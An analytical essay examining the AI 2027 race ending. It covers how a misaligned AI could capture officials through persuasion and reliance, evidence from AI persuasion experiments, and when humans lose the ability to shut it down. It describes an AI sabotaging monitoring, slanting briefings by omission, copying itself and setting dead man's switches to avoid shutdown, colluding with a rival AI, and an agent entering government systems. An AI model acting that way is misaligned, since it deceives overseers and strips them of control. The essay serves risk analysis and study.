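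The scenario therefore doesn't require superhuman persuasion. An AI with ordinary political skill could keep officials on side if it had Agent-5's access and technical lead, and if officials mistakenly believed it worked for them. The comparison with a lobbyist is most convincing for the Oversight Committee and the White House, which were already in favour, and least convincing for the opposition.

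The step also depends on speed. Alexander concluded from the scenario that if AI develops this fast, there will be no time for a popular campaign or legislation, and safety will depend on a few company insiders. If the same events took three years, Agent-5 would have to get through at least one national election and a lot of litigation, and critics would have more time to find evidence that was more than circumstantial.

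### AI advisers in government in 2026

By late 2026 officials in several countries were using AI every day, though mostly for drafting, searching and summarising. The largest known case is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. It had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users six months later (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, September 2026) also quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer, who rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". About 3 million military and civilian workers have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). These figures count people and don't measure how many decisions depended on a model's advice.

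Congress's use of chatbots has been less centralised. For *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), the Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, who described using chatbots to draft amendments, write speeches and prepare questions for hearings. One subcommittee had asked AI to suggest witnesses. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted an answer from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the defence bill. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and says it is like talking to an expert who is not always correct.

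Senator Angus King consulted Claude on his phone during a hearing with the energy secretary, as Larreal reported in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (2026). King finds it very useful for data but is careful with its analysis. His caution is a sensible guard against errors, but it would not have protected the deputy energy secretary, whose paper contained only accurate data.

Some of this text now passes between the overseers and the people they oversee. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials doing so, and the members who receive such reports may use AI to prepare their questions. People are already arguing, without a persuasive AI to prompt them, that Congress needs AI to keep up. The Library of Congress has asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, help its research service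 brief lawmakers. *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes the acting librarian's warning that without one, both the library and Congress "will be left behind". People familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post that the House was moving quickly for a similar reason, to keep pace with the executive branch.

Congress has rules on how staff may use AI, but few people enforce them. A House policy from September 2024 generally allows AI for internal work that does not involve major decisions, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. Most of the staffers who spoke to The Washington Post did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined anyone for breaking them. Senator Elissa Slotkin is stricter. She bars her staff from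 using AI to generate final products such as speeches, and she has introduced unannounced spot checks.

The British government relies on individual officials in much the same way. Draft guidance in the Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably* makes them responsible for any decision they make with AI and requires them to check its output. The Ministry of Defence also leaves such checks to individual staff and keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents, as Thomas reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026). Koopman reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (2026) that the AI minister had ordered changes to other British guidance, which had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI. Irish departments are stricter, allowing some AI tools but forbidding civil servants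 to generate answers with them, as Hosford reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (2026).

Britain's asylum system comes closest to the worked case above. In October 2026, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reported that the Home Office was using two AI tools in every asylum decision. One summarises the applicant's case and the other searches policy and country information. Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. A summary that leaves out an important fact can change a decision without recommending anything, and at that rate experts would miss nearly all such summaries. There is no sign that either tool has aims of its own, so the danger here is error.

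There is much less evidence that top officials follow AI advice on major decisions. When photographs suggested that ChatGPT had contributed to a speech by Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Downing Street said that an aide had asked it for feedback on a finished draft and that nobody had used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). Senate offices may use only chatbots, not the more advanced tools that senators are debating how to regulate, as McDaniel reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026).

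Governments can still choose among AI suppliers. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's portal began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August. In March, *Senate Clears ChatGPT for Staff but Anthropic’s Claude Is Nowhere* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reported that the Senate had approved three chatbots but not Claude, and that the Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic, which was suing. The Senate probably lost little by going without Claude, because the other three could do much the same work. In the scenario, officials who gave up Agent-5 in December 2027 would have to use a far weaker system, and they would expect China to continue with its own AI.

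## What experiments show about AI persuasion and reliance on AI advice

Researchers have measured two things Agent-5 would need to capture a government, though nobody has run an experiment on the capture itself. Agent-5 would have to change officials' minds at least some of the time, and officials would have to follow its advice even when the advice was bad for them. Researchers have studied persuasion more, but reliance more closely matches the race ending, where officials bring their questions to Agent-5 and seldom need persuading.

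### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, then rated the statement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants had kept 36–42% of the change.

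Election experiments gave similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. Three to five rounds of conversation moved people more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), while an official who trusts Agent-5 has no such warning.

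In the race ending, officials also have to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). A short conversation with an AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

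At first, Agent-5 needs officials' approval more than it needs to change their minds, since it only has to keep the government on its existing course. The petition results therefore fit the story better than the opinion results do. But signing a petition takes a minute and has almost no consequences for the signer. To support the claim of capture, experiments would have to find a similar effect on people who know the subject and will have to answer for the decision.

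### Chatbots against trained persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found practically no difference overall. The results varied a lot with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive a strong model would be in a long conversation.

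In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants more for correct answers to a ten-question quiz, and paid human persuaders more when participants chose the answer the persuaders argued for. The persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer. On those questions, participants got 55.1% right with Claude and 62.4% with a human, compared with 70.2% for participants who took the quiz alone.

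The human persuaders in that study were ordinary online workers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against expert debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The effects below are in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

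| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

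These results lend some support to AI 2027's claim that an adviser with the political skill of a typical lobbyist would be enough, because existing models already beat skilled people at persuasion, which is one part of a lobbyist's job. But a lobbyist also has contacts, a reputation and years of dealings with the same offices. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed, and that experienced politicians or negotiators might do better. A closer test would compare how well a model and working lobbyists persuade legislative staff about a real bill.

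The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation would not keep an official persuaded for a year, but Agent-5 talks with officials for hours every day, and nobody knows whether repetition would sustain or increase the effect.

### What made the chatbots persuasive

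Making a model bigger makes it only modestly more persuasive. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve replies would persuade the listener most, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and brought a small one roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations produced no measurable gain.

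Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalisation as conflicting. These results are only weak evidence against the race ending, because the models in the 2025 experiments had only a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and at most nine personal details, while Agent-5 has read its targets' emails and can offer them favours.

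The most successful approach was to supply a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than either. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training.

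The AI's advantage over the debaters also came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the race ending, officials mostly talk to Agent-5 by video, and speech is slow. The advantage measured in these experiments may therefore apply more to Agent-5's written briefings than to its charismatic avatars.

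Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the more persuasive version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. In the debater experiments, listeners were about as likely to think their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of its claims were false.

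However, the falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 experiments and the election study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than truth. Models probably run short of good facts when they have to produce so many. An AI that knew more could stay accurate and lose little persuasiveness, as Agent-5 does in its paper for the deputy energy secretary.

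That paper misleads by leaving things out, and these experiments did not isolate the effect of omission. A direct test would give two groups equally long briefings that contain only true statements but omit different considerations. If the groups reached different decisions even though they could ask questions, that would support the account of capture. If readers usually asked about the missing considerations, that would weaken it.

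### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The experiment closest to prolonged use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), produced much smaller effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people into groups. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot throughout. A third used the unmodified chatbot but finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

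Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to shifts in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month of about 1 percentage point from the secret persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation.

The main obstacle was that people seldom talked about anything relevant. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, and the share rose to 60% by the end, though those people had typically seen only a few passing mentions. If they accounted for the whole effect, it was about 0.057 standard deviations per person, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed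 no sign that the effect was growing.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. This is convincing for the general public but much less reassuring about officials, who would ask Agent-5 about arms control or AI safety as part of their job. A smaller test in the same project comes closer to the officials' situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view of social media to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

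So a slanted answer has a moderate effect when people are already asking the question, which is far from capture. The evidence of capture would be stronger if the gap between the groups widened month by month, or if users still trusted the slanted chatbot after someone showed them a balanced answer. During the four weeks before the main experiment, average trust in the chatbot rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

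### Following an AI that is wrong

People can rely too much on a machine's advice, which psychologists call *automation bias*, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which they call *algorithm aversion*. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

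Participants who were least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The figure rose to 29% at moderate familiarity and fell to 22% at the highest level. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The pattern is a reason to worry about officials who use an AI every day without learning how it could mislead them, but the study did not follow anyone over time.

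*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best evidence on people close to the profession. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, who did the same task. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to check its answer, the cadets had about an 8% chance of following the AI, compared with 18% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice.

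This counts against easy capture and suggests that training may help. But the comparison has weaknesses. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were all students at an American academy who had yet to command anyone. The calculation also leaves out the harder rounds, which are more like a decision about a pause treaty. In those rounds, the picture completely hid one of the identifying features and nobody could verify the advice.

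The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that it was still being tested. That is sensible if the testing is honest, but Agent-5 designed much of the system that monitors it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

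In military accidents, professionals have both relied too much on automated systems and wrongly rejected their output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated identification system and an established habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Officials who sometimes ignored Agent-5's good advice would be harder for it to capture only if they also ignored its bad advice on the few questions that mattered to its goals.

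People do become wary of an AI once they catch it misleading them. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, some participants stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Catching a human persuader in the same way made no significant difference. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question. Suspicion of an AI's motives can have a similar effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

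These results give the most support to doubts that officials could be captured. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, on questions where many people knew the right one. In the example of the deputy energy secretary, Agent-5 slanted its advice on four of 200 decisions, and she had no list of right answers to check it against. To weaken the case that officials could be captured, an experiment would have to show that people also notice bias when it is that rare.

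Officials in the story also become fond of Agent-5. None of these experiments used an AI built to flatter people or measured how hard people found it to give up such an AI. In the debater experiments, the AI with shorter, slower replies lost about 12 points on ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned, but only six or seven on how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed talking to it. This is only a hint that information persuaded people more than charm did, and it does not show whether charm would stop someone from looking for a second opinion. To test that, researchers would have to tell regular users that a pleasant adviser was biased and see whether they switched to a duller one.

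### A test closer to the story

All the chatbots in these experiments argued for positions researchers had assigned them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading models carried out the persuasion task in every conversation. But none of the chatbots in these experiments was pursuing an aim of its own or choosing when it was safe to mislead someone. The experiments also didn't include a second AI working against the first, which a rival company or government might use.

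A better test would use legislative staff or civil servants, who could consent in advance to occasional misleading advice on simulated decisions. Suppose 100 of them each made 200 decisions over several months with an AI that slanted its advice on four of them, while another 100 made the same decisions with an honest version. Each group would make 400 decisions on those four questions. If the decisions were independent, that would be enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. The researchers would also record how often participants noticed the slant.

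A large difference that few people noticed would be much better evidence for capture than anything above. No difference, or early detection by many of the staff, would be strong evidence against it. Half of each group could also receive a short briefing from an independent expert before every decision. If the briefing removed most of the slant, Agent-5 could capture such people only by also controlling their other advisers or getting them to stop consulting anyone else.

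## When humans lose the ability to stop the AI

Premise 3 of the argument is that after some date, the people in charge can no longer take back the trust and autonomy they have given the AI. That date is the point of no return, the last time humans could realistically regain control. It can come well before anyone notices that an AI has taken over.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the date that matters is when it becomes too late to change where things are heading. People who ask when AI might take over usually picture a different moment, when an AI has firm political control, orders humans about and monopolises violence. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same argument about climate change, where the damage arrives long after the last chance to prevent it.

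Kokotajlo gives three examples, none of which involves an AI governing anything. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and competitors are about to build their own. In another, weaker AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so tribal that governments will not take the risk seriously.

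His definition puts the date at the point when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer make much difference. In the race ending, that could be as early as October 2027, when the worried researchers lose the vote on Agent-4. The date is later for humans in general, including a President who has never thought much about AI safety.

Takeover can come later still, because people may lose any realistic chance of stopping an AI before it controls much. In the race ending, this gap is a few months at most.

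Kokotajlo says that humans might lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. If the loss is gradual, the date of the point of no return depends on the threshold chosen, so two people who agree about every event in the story could still give different dates. One might choose the day when the chance of humans regaining control falls below 10% for good, and the other the day when it falls below 1% for good.

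### Knowing, deciding and shutting down

To stop an AI on purpose, people need three things at once. They need the technical ability to shut down every copy and keep any from restarting elsewhere. They need the political ability to order a shutdown, so people with authority must be able to agree in time and others must be willing to carry out the order. And they need to know there is a reason to shut it down, with evidence that would convince whoever decides.

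In August 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, a small group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. The government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. This system depends on someone detecting a problem, so once Agent-5 has sabotaged the monitoring, people could still have a working shutdown system but see no reason to use it.

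Losing one ability can also weaken another. If a shutdown would black out hospitals or leave the country defenceless, fewer officials will vote for it, even with good evidence. But an open attack by the AI could end months of committee debate within an hour, so Agent-5 has a strong reason not to attack while a shutdown would still work.

### Why a working plug may not be enough

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 might be able to launch a coup in December 2027, but this would be risky because humans could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. This seems to conflict with the scenario's claim that December was probably the last month in which humans had "any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

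The chance of stopping Agent-5 is the chance that officials order a shutdown, multiplied by the chance that it works if they do. Suppose that in December these chances are 10% and 80%. The chance of stopping Agent-5 is then 8%. Suppose that for the whole of 2028 they are 1% and 50%. A shutdown would still work half the time, but the chance of stopping Agent-5 has fallen to 0.5%, mostly because officials are much less likely to order one.

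Because humans can still switch Agent-5 off, it mostly follows the rules. But this good behaviour also makes officials less likely to switch it off.

If the Americans shut down only Agent-5, humans could still lose control of the future to China's misaligned AI, DeepCent-2. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined AI, too, one developer's caution achieves little if others carry on. The pause treaty that the President turned down in November may therefore have been a better opportunity to keep control than shutting down Agent-5.

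### Six possible dates

At least six events in the story could mark the point of no return. The entries below are partly judgement calls, because *AI 2027* does not assess the three abilities separately.

| Event | Knowledge of a reason to stop | Political ability | Technical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027: vote on Agent-4 | Worrying but inconclusive evidence | Yes; the vote is 6–4 | Probably, though Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity |
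| November 2027: Agent-5 gains autonomy | Agent-5 keeps new evidence from appearing | Formally intact, but the committee is jubilant | Probably |
| December 2027: officials come to rely on Agent-5 | Circumstantial evidence that most people dismiss | Weak | Likely |
| Mid-2028: monitoring no longer works | Almost none | Officials nearly always follow Agent-5's advice | Doubtful, and very costly to use |
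| 2029: Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | Almost none | Only nominal | Very doubtful, with no rival AI to help |
| By mid-2030: robots can do without people | Too late to help | Only nominal | None |

In October, humans still have all three abilities. The committee would have stopped using Agent-4 if two members had changed their votes. It therefore fails to stop the AI while humans still can.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the decisive change comes in November. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he agrees that "the game is basically over" once Agent-5 can influence the people meant to control it. He thinks it is probably too late by December. In the story, it is too late because Agent-5 is superintelligent. In his own, slightly slower forecast, it is because humans cannot coordinate well enough. His version leaves more room for prevention,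 since governments can practise coordinating before they face such an AI.

Harms also thinks humans would lose the technical ability earlier. *AI 2027* says Agent-4 has no reason to try to escape its data centres, because it can expect more trust if it behaves. Harms replies that the slowdown ending shows the reason. Agent-4 would see that the committee might shut it down, so it would copy itself elsewhere and set up dead man's switches that trigger if its owners turn it off. It might also find a country willing to host it.

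The 6–4 vote supports Harms, because Agent-4 came close to losing everything by waiting. But an escape attempt, if noticed, would give the researchers the proof they lacked. Agent-4 has to weigh the risk of losing the vote against the risk of getting caught, and the story doesn't give enough information to say which is greater. If Harms is right, the committee could vote to stop Agent-4 after already losing the ability to do so.

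By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but it has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power and the public is using it too. Someone who doubts that officials could become so dependent in two months could reasonably date the loss of the ability to stop the AI to this point. The Americans have one more physical opportunity to stop it in 2029, when they replace all the chips that run Agent-5 and could leave the new ones switched off, but they think the new AI is the solution.

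December 2027 is a defensible estimate, but no single event separates it from January 2028. The estimate mainly reflects a judgement about how quickly officials would stop considering a shutdown.

### The election of November 2028

The American presidential election of November 2028 falls after the monitoring has failed but before Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5. The race ending does not mention the election. The new President would take office in January 2029.

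An election could matter because voters can replace the current administration, which Agent-5 has spent months winning over, without having to change its mind. A new President could arrive with no attachment to Agent-5, advisers who had avoided using it, and a promise to switch it off.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a candidate wins, a 50% chance that the winner keeps the promise after hearing the official briefings, and a 50% chance that the shutdown works. Together these give a 5% chance of stopping Agent-5, which is low but still a plausible chance. At least one of these figures must be much lower for December 2027 to be the last month with a plausible chance of stopping it.

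AI 2027 describes a public that, by mid-2028, is happy to have AI take its jobs because Agent-5 is managing the transition so well. People who warned of disaster are now mocked. Agent-5 could also advise both election campaigns, so voters would be choosing between candidates with the same adviser.

The slowdown ending, also by the AI Futures Project, does describe the election. In March 2028, most voters want AI to stop, and the Vice President is trailing badly. By September, the government has released more information and made a peace deal with China, and the Vice President leads by five points. The Oversight Committee gives both parties equal access to its AI, and the Vice President wins easily. In the race ending, Agent-5 could presumably improve the public mood just as much. The slowdown ending also suggests that Congress could do little if every AI in government, industry and the military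 opposed it.

Harms thinks the lack of partisanship in that campaign is far too hopeful and expects bitter political divisions. In the race ending, those divisions might help humans by making it harder for Agent-5 to keep both sides happy. But he also expects AI at Agent-5's level to win over most of the public, so a candidate who promised to shut it down would get few votes.

The most serious gap in the story is that *AI 2027* does not explain what happens to the 2028 presidential primary campaigns. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that all the candidates will sound cautious about AI by the general election, so voters will make the real choice in the primaries, which are open in both parties. People who want a cautious President would therefore need to find or persuade candidates by the end of 2027. In the race ending, the memo about Agent-4 leaks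 in October 2027, when primary campaigns would already be under way. Candidates could make the memo their main issue before Agent-5 had any access to politicians.

Several commentators expect AI to dominate the real 2028 election. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be its most important issue, although it played no part in the 2024 race. In *Everything converges in 2028* (2026), Axios predicts anti-AI candidates in both parties. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, sees Democrats, Republicans and technology companies converging on giving the public a stake in the wealth from AI. An election about how to share that wealth might not settle whether anyone should be able to switch the AI off.

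If the race ending happened 18 months later, the committee would vote on Agent-4 in April 2029. By then, voters would have chosen a President after a campaign about AI, and Agent-5 would not yet exist. The delay would change little else in the argument, but it could make the election one of the best chances to stop the AI.

### Machines that still need people

An obvious objection is that AI 2027 puts the point of no return too early. In 2028, people still provide most of the electricity, repairs and replacement parts that data centres need. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that if everyone suddenly died in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that such an AI would remain vulnerable to power cuts, sabotage and airstrikes. If it tried to build ordinary robots to replace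 humans, people would see them and attack before it had finished.

AIs could depend on human workers for a long time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AIs could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20, because machines cannot finish many small jobs alone and some knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there.

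Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would want to track how that number falls, because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands might be able to rely on a small group it had coerced or won over. Humanity as a whole could then lose its leverage over the AI before robots could do every job.

An AI might also survive a break with humans before it could replace them all. It wouldn't need to make new chips immediately if the existing ones lasted until it could build a factory. Its urgent needs would mainly be power, cooling and basic repairs.

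The main reply to the objection is that people must decide to use their leverage. A dictator also depends on the labour of people who could end the regime by stopping work together, yet dictatorships can last for decades. Each worker needs a reason to stop and some confidence that others will do the same. In the race ending, workers move to the new economic zones for very high pay and follow Agent-5's instructions. People see the robots, but Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in building them. In a January 2026 post, Cotra also thinks it plausible that AIs could firmly control the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

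A small crew could cut the power to a single data centre on its own. But Agent-5 runs in many places, including secure government systems, so other copies would remain. The crew would also have to act against orders, without good evidence that anything was wrong.

This reply is convincing for the two and a half years between December 2027 and the killing, but would be less so if the robots took much longer. If there were a 2% chance each year that some accident or discovery led people to shut the AI down, the total chance would be about 4% over two years and about 64% over 50. The yearly chance might fall as people came to trust the AI more, but on Lee's timetable the AI would have to avoid a serious mistake for decades. Whether the point of no return comes early therefore depends partly on how quickly robots can replace human workers.

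### Late discoveries and open debate in 2026

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an AI agent from OpenAI gained access on 18 June 2026 to four Australian government systems, including one that held health statistics. OpenAI found the access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after a different incident, and emailed a public government inbox on 10 September. The government agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

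OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the problem and nearly four more to tell the government. The agency then took another 12 days to ask for more information. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before telling the government, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the government's anger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to show delays within the government as well.

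These delays would be very damaging on the race ending's timetable. The government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened. With the same delay, it would not learn until 2028 about anything an AI did on or after 9 October 2027. By then, according to *AI 2027*, humans would probably have lost their last plausible chance of control.

The incident also gives some reason for hope, because OpenAI found the problem and the public learned of it. A review of old records can work if the records are accurate, but Agent-5 would have far more opportunity to tamper with them. One discovered incident is also weak evidence of how many others nobody has found.

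The political debate in 2026 gives more reason to doubt the story's timetable. In *AI 2027*, officials discuss an AI arms control treaty in August 2027, and widespread demands for a pause follow the leak in October. In reality, several AI executives had already endorsed a slowdown by September 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power among more companies and countries, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. One of the plan's aims is to keep the whole transition reversible, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo about it.

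This suggests officials would be less likely to face the question for the first time during a crisis. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop. The Pentagon's top AI officer, for example, rejects a slowdown on much the same grounds as the winning side in the vote on Agent-4. Even in the group's recommended scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027 that changes little, according to a summary by SmarterX.

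Preparation could make more difference than debate alone. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the United States must prepare now if it wants to control the pace of automated AI research later, although its authors are not certain that the benefits of doing so would outweigh the costs. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee has no tested way to pause without giving China the lead. If it had already agreed on a temporary pause with China, and both sides had practised checking each other's compliance, the worried researchers might have won the two extra votes they needed.

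## The US–China arms race as a reason to give AIs factories and weapons

By mid-2028 in the race ending, officials have no realistic chance of stopping Agent-5, but it still depends on people to build and repair its machines, and people still command armed forces that could destroy those machines. Premise 4 of the argument requires the AI to gain factories, robots and weapons that do not depend on humans. In the story, humans provide all of these because they fear another country.

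Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's AIs to build terrifying new weapons. *AI 2027* mentions drones, robots, hypersonic missiles, interceptors and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises a way to counter them within months. The commanders are uncomfortable about letting machines act without a person's approval, but they agree and speed up Agent-5's deployment. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument. To build faster, both governments create special economic zones where regulations are waived and an AI acts as central planner.

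The factories will eventually let the AIs do without human labour. Control of the weapons also matters to them, because an army under human command could bomb the factories. People's motive for handing over the factories may not explain why they also hand over the weapons.

### The AIs cooperate before the race begins

*AI 2027* describes these warnings only after Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have agreed to support each other against the humans. The arms race is therefore partly staged, because the AIs urging the two sides on are partners, although the weapons and the officials' fear are real.

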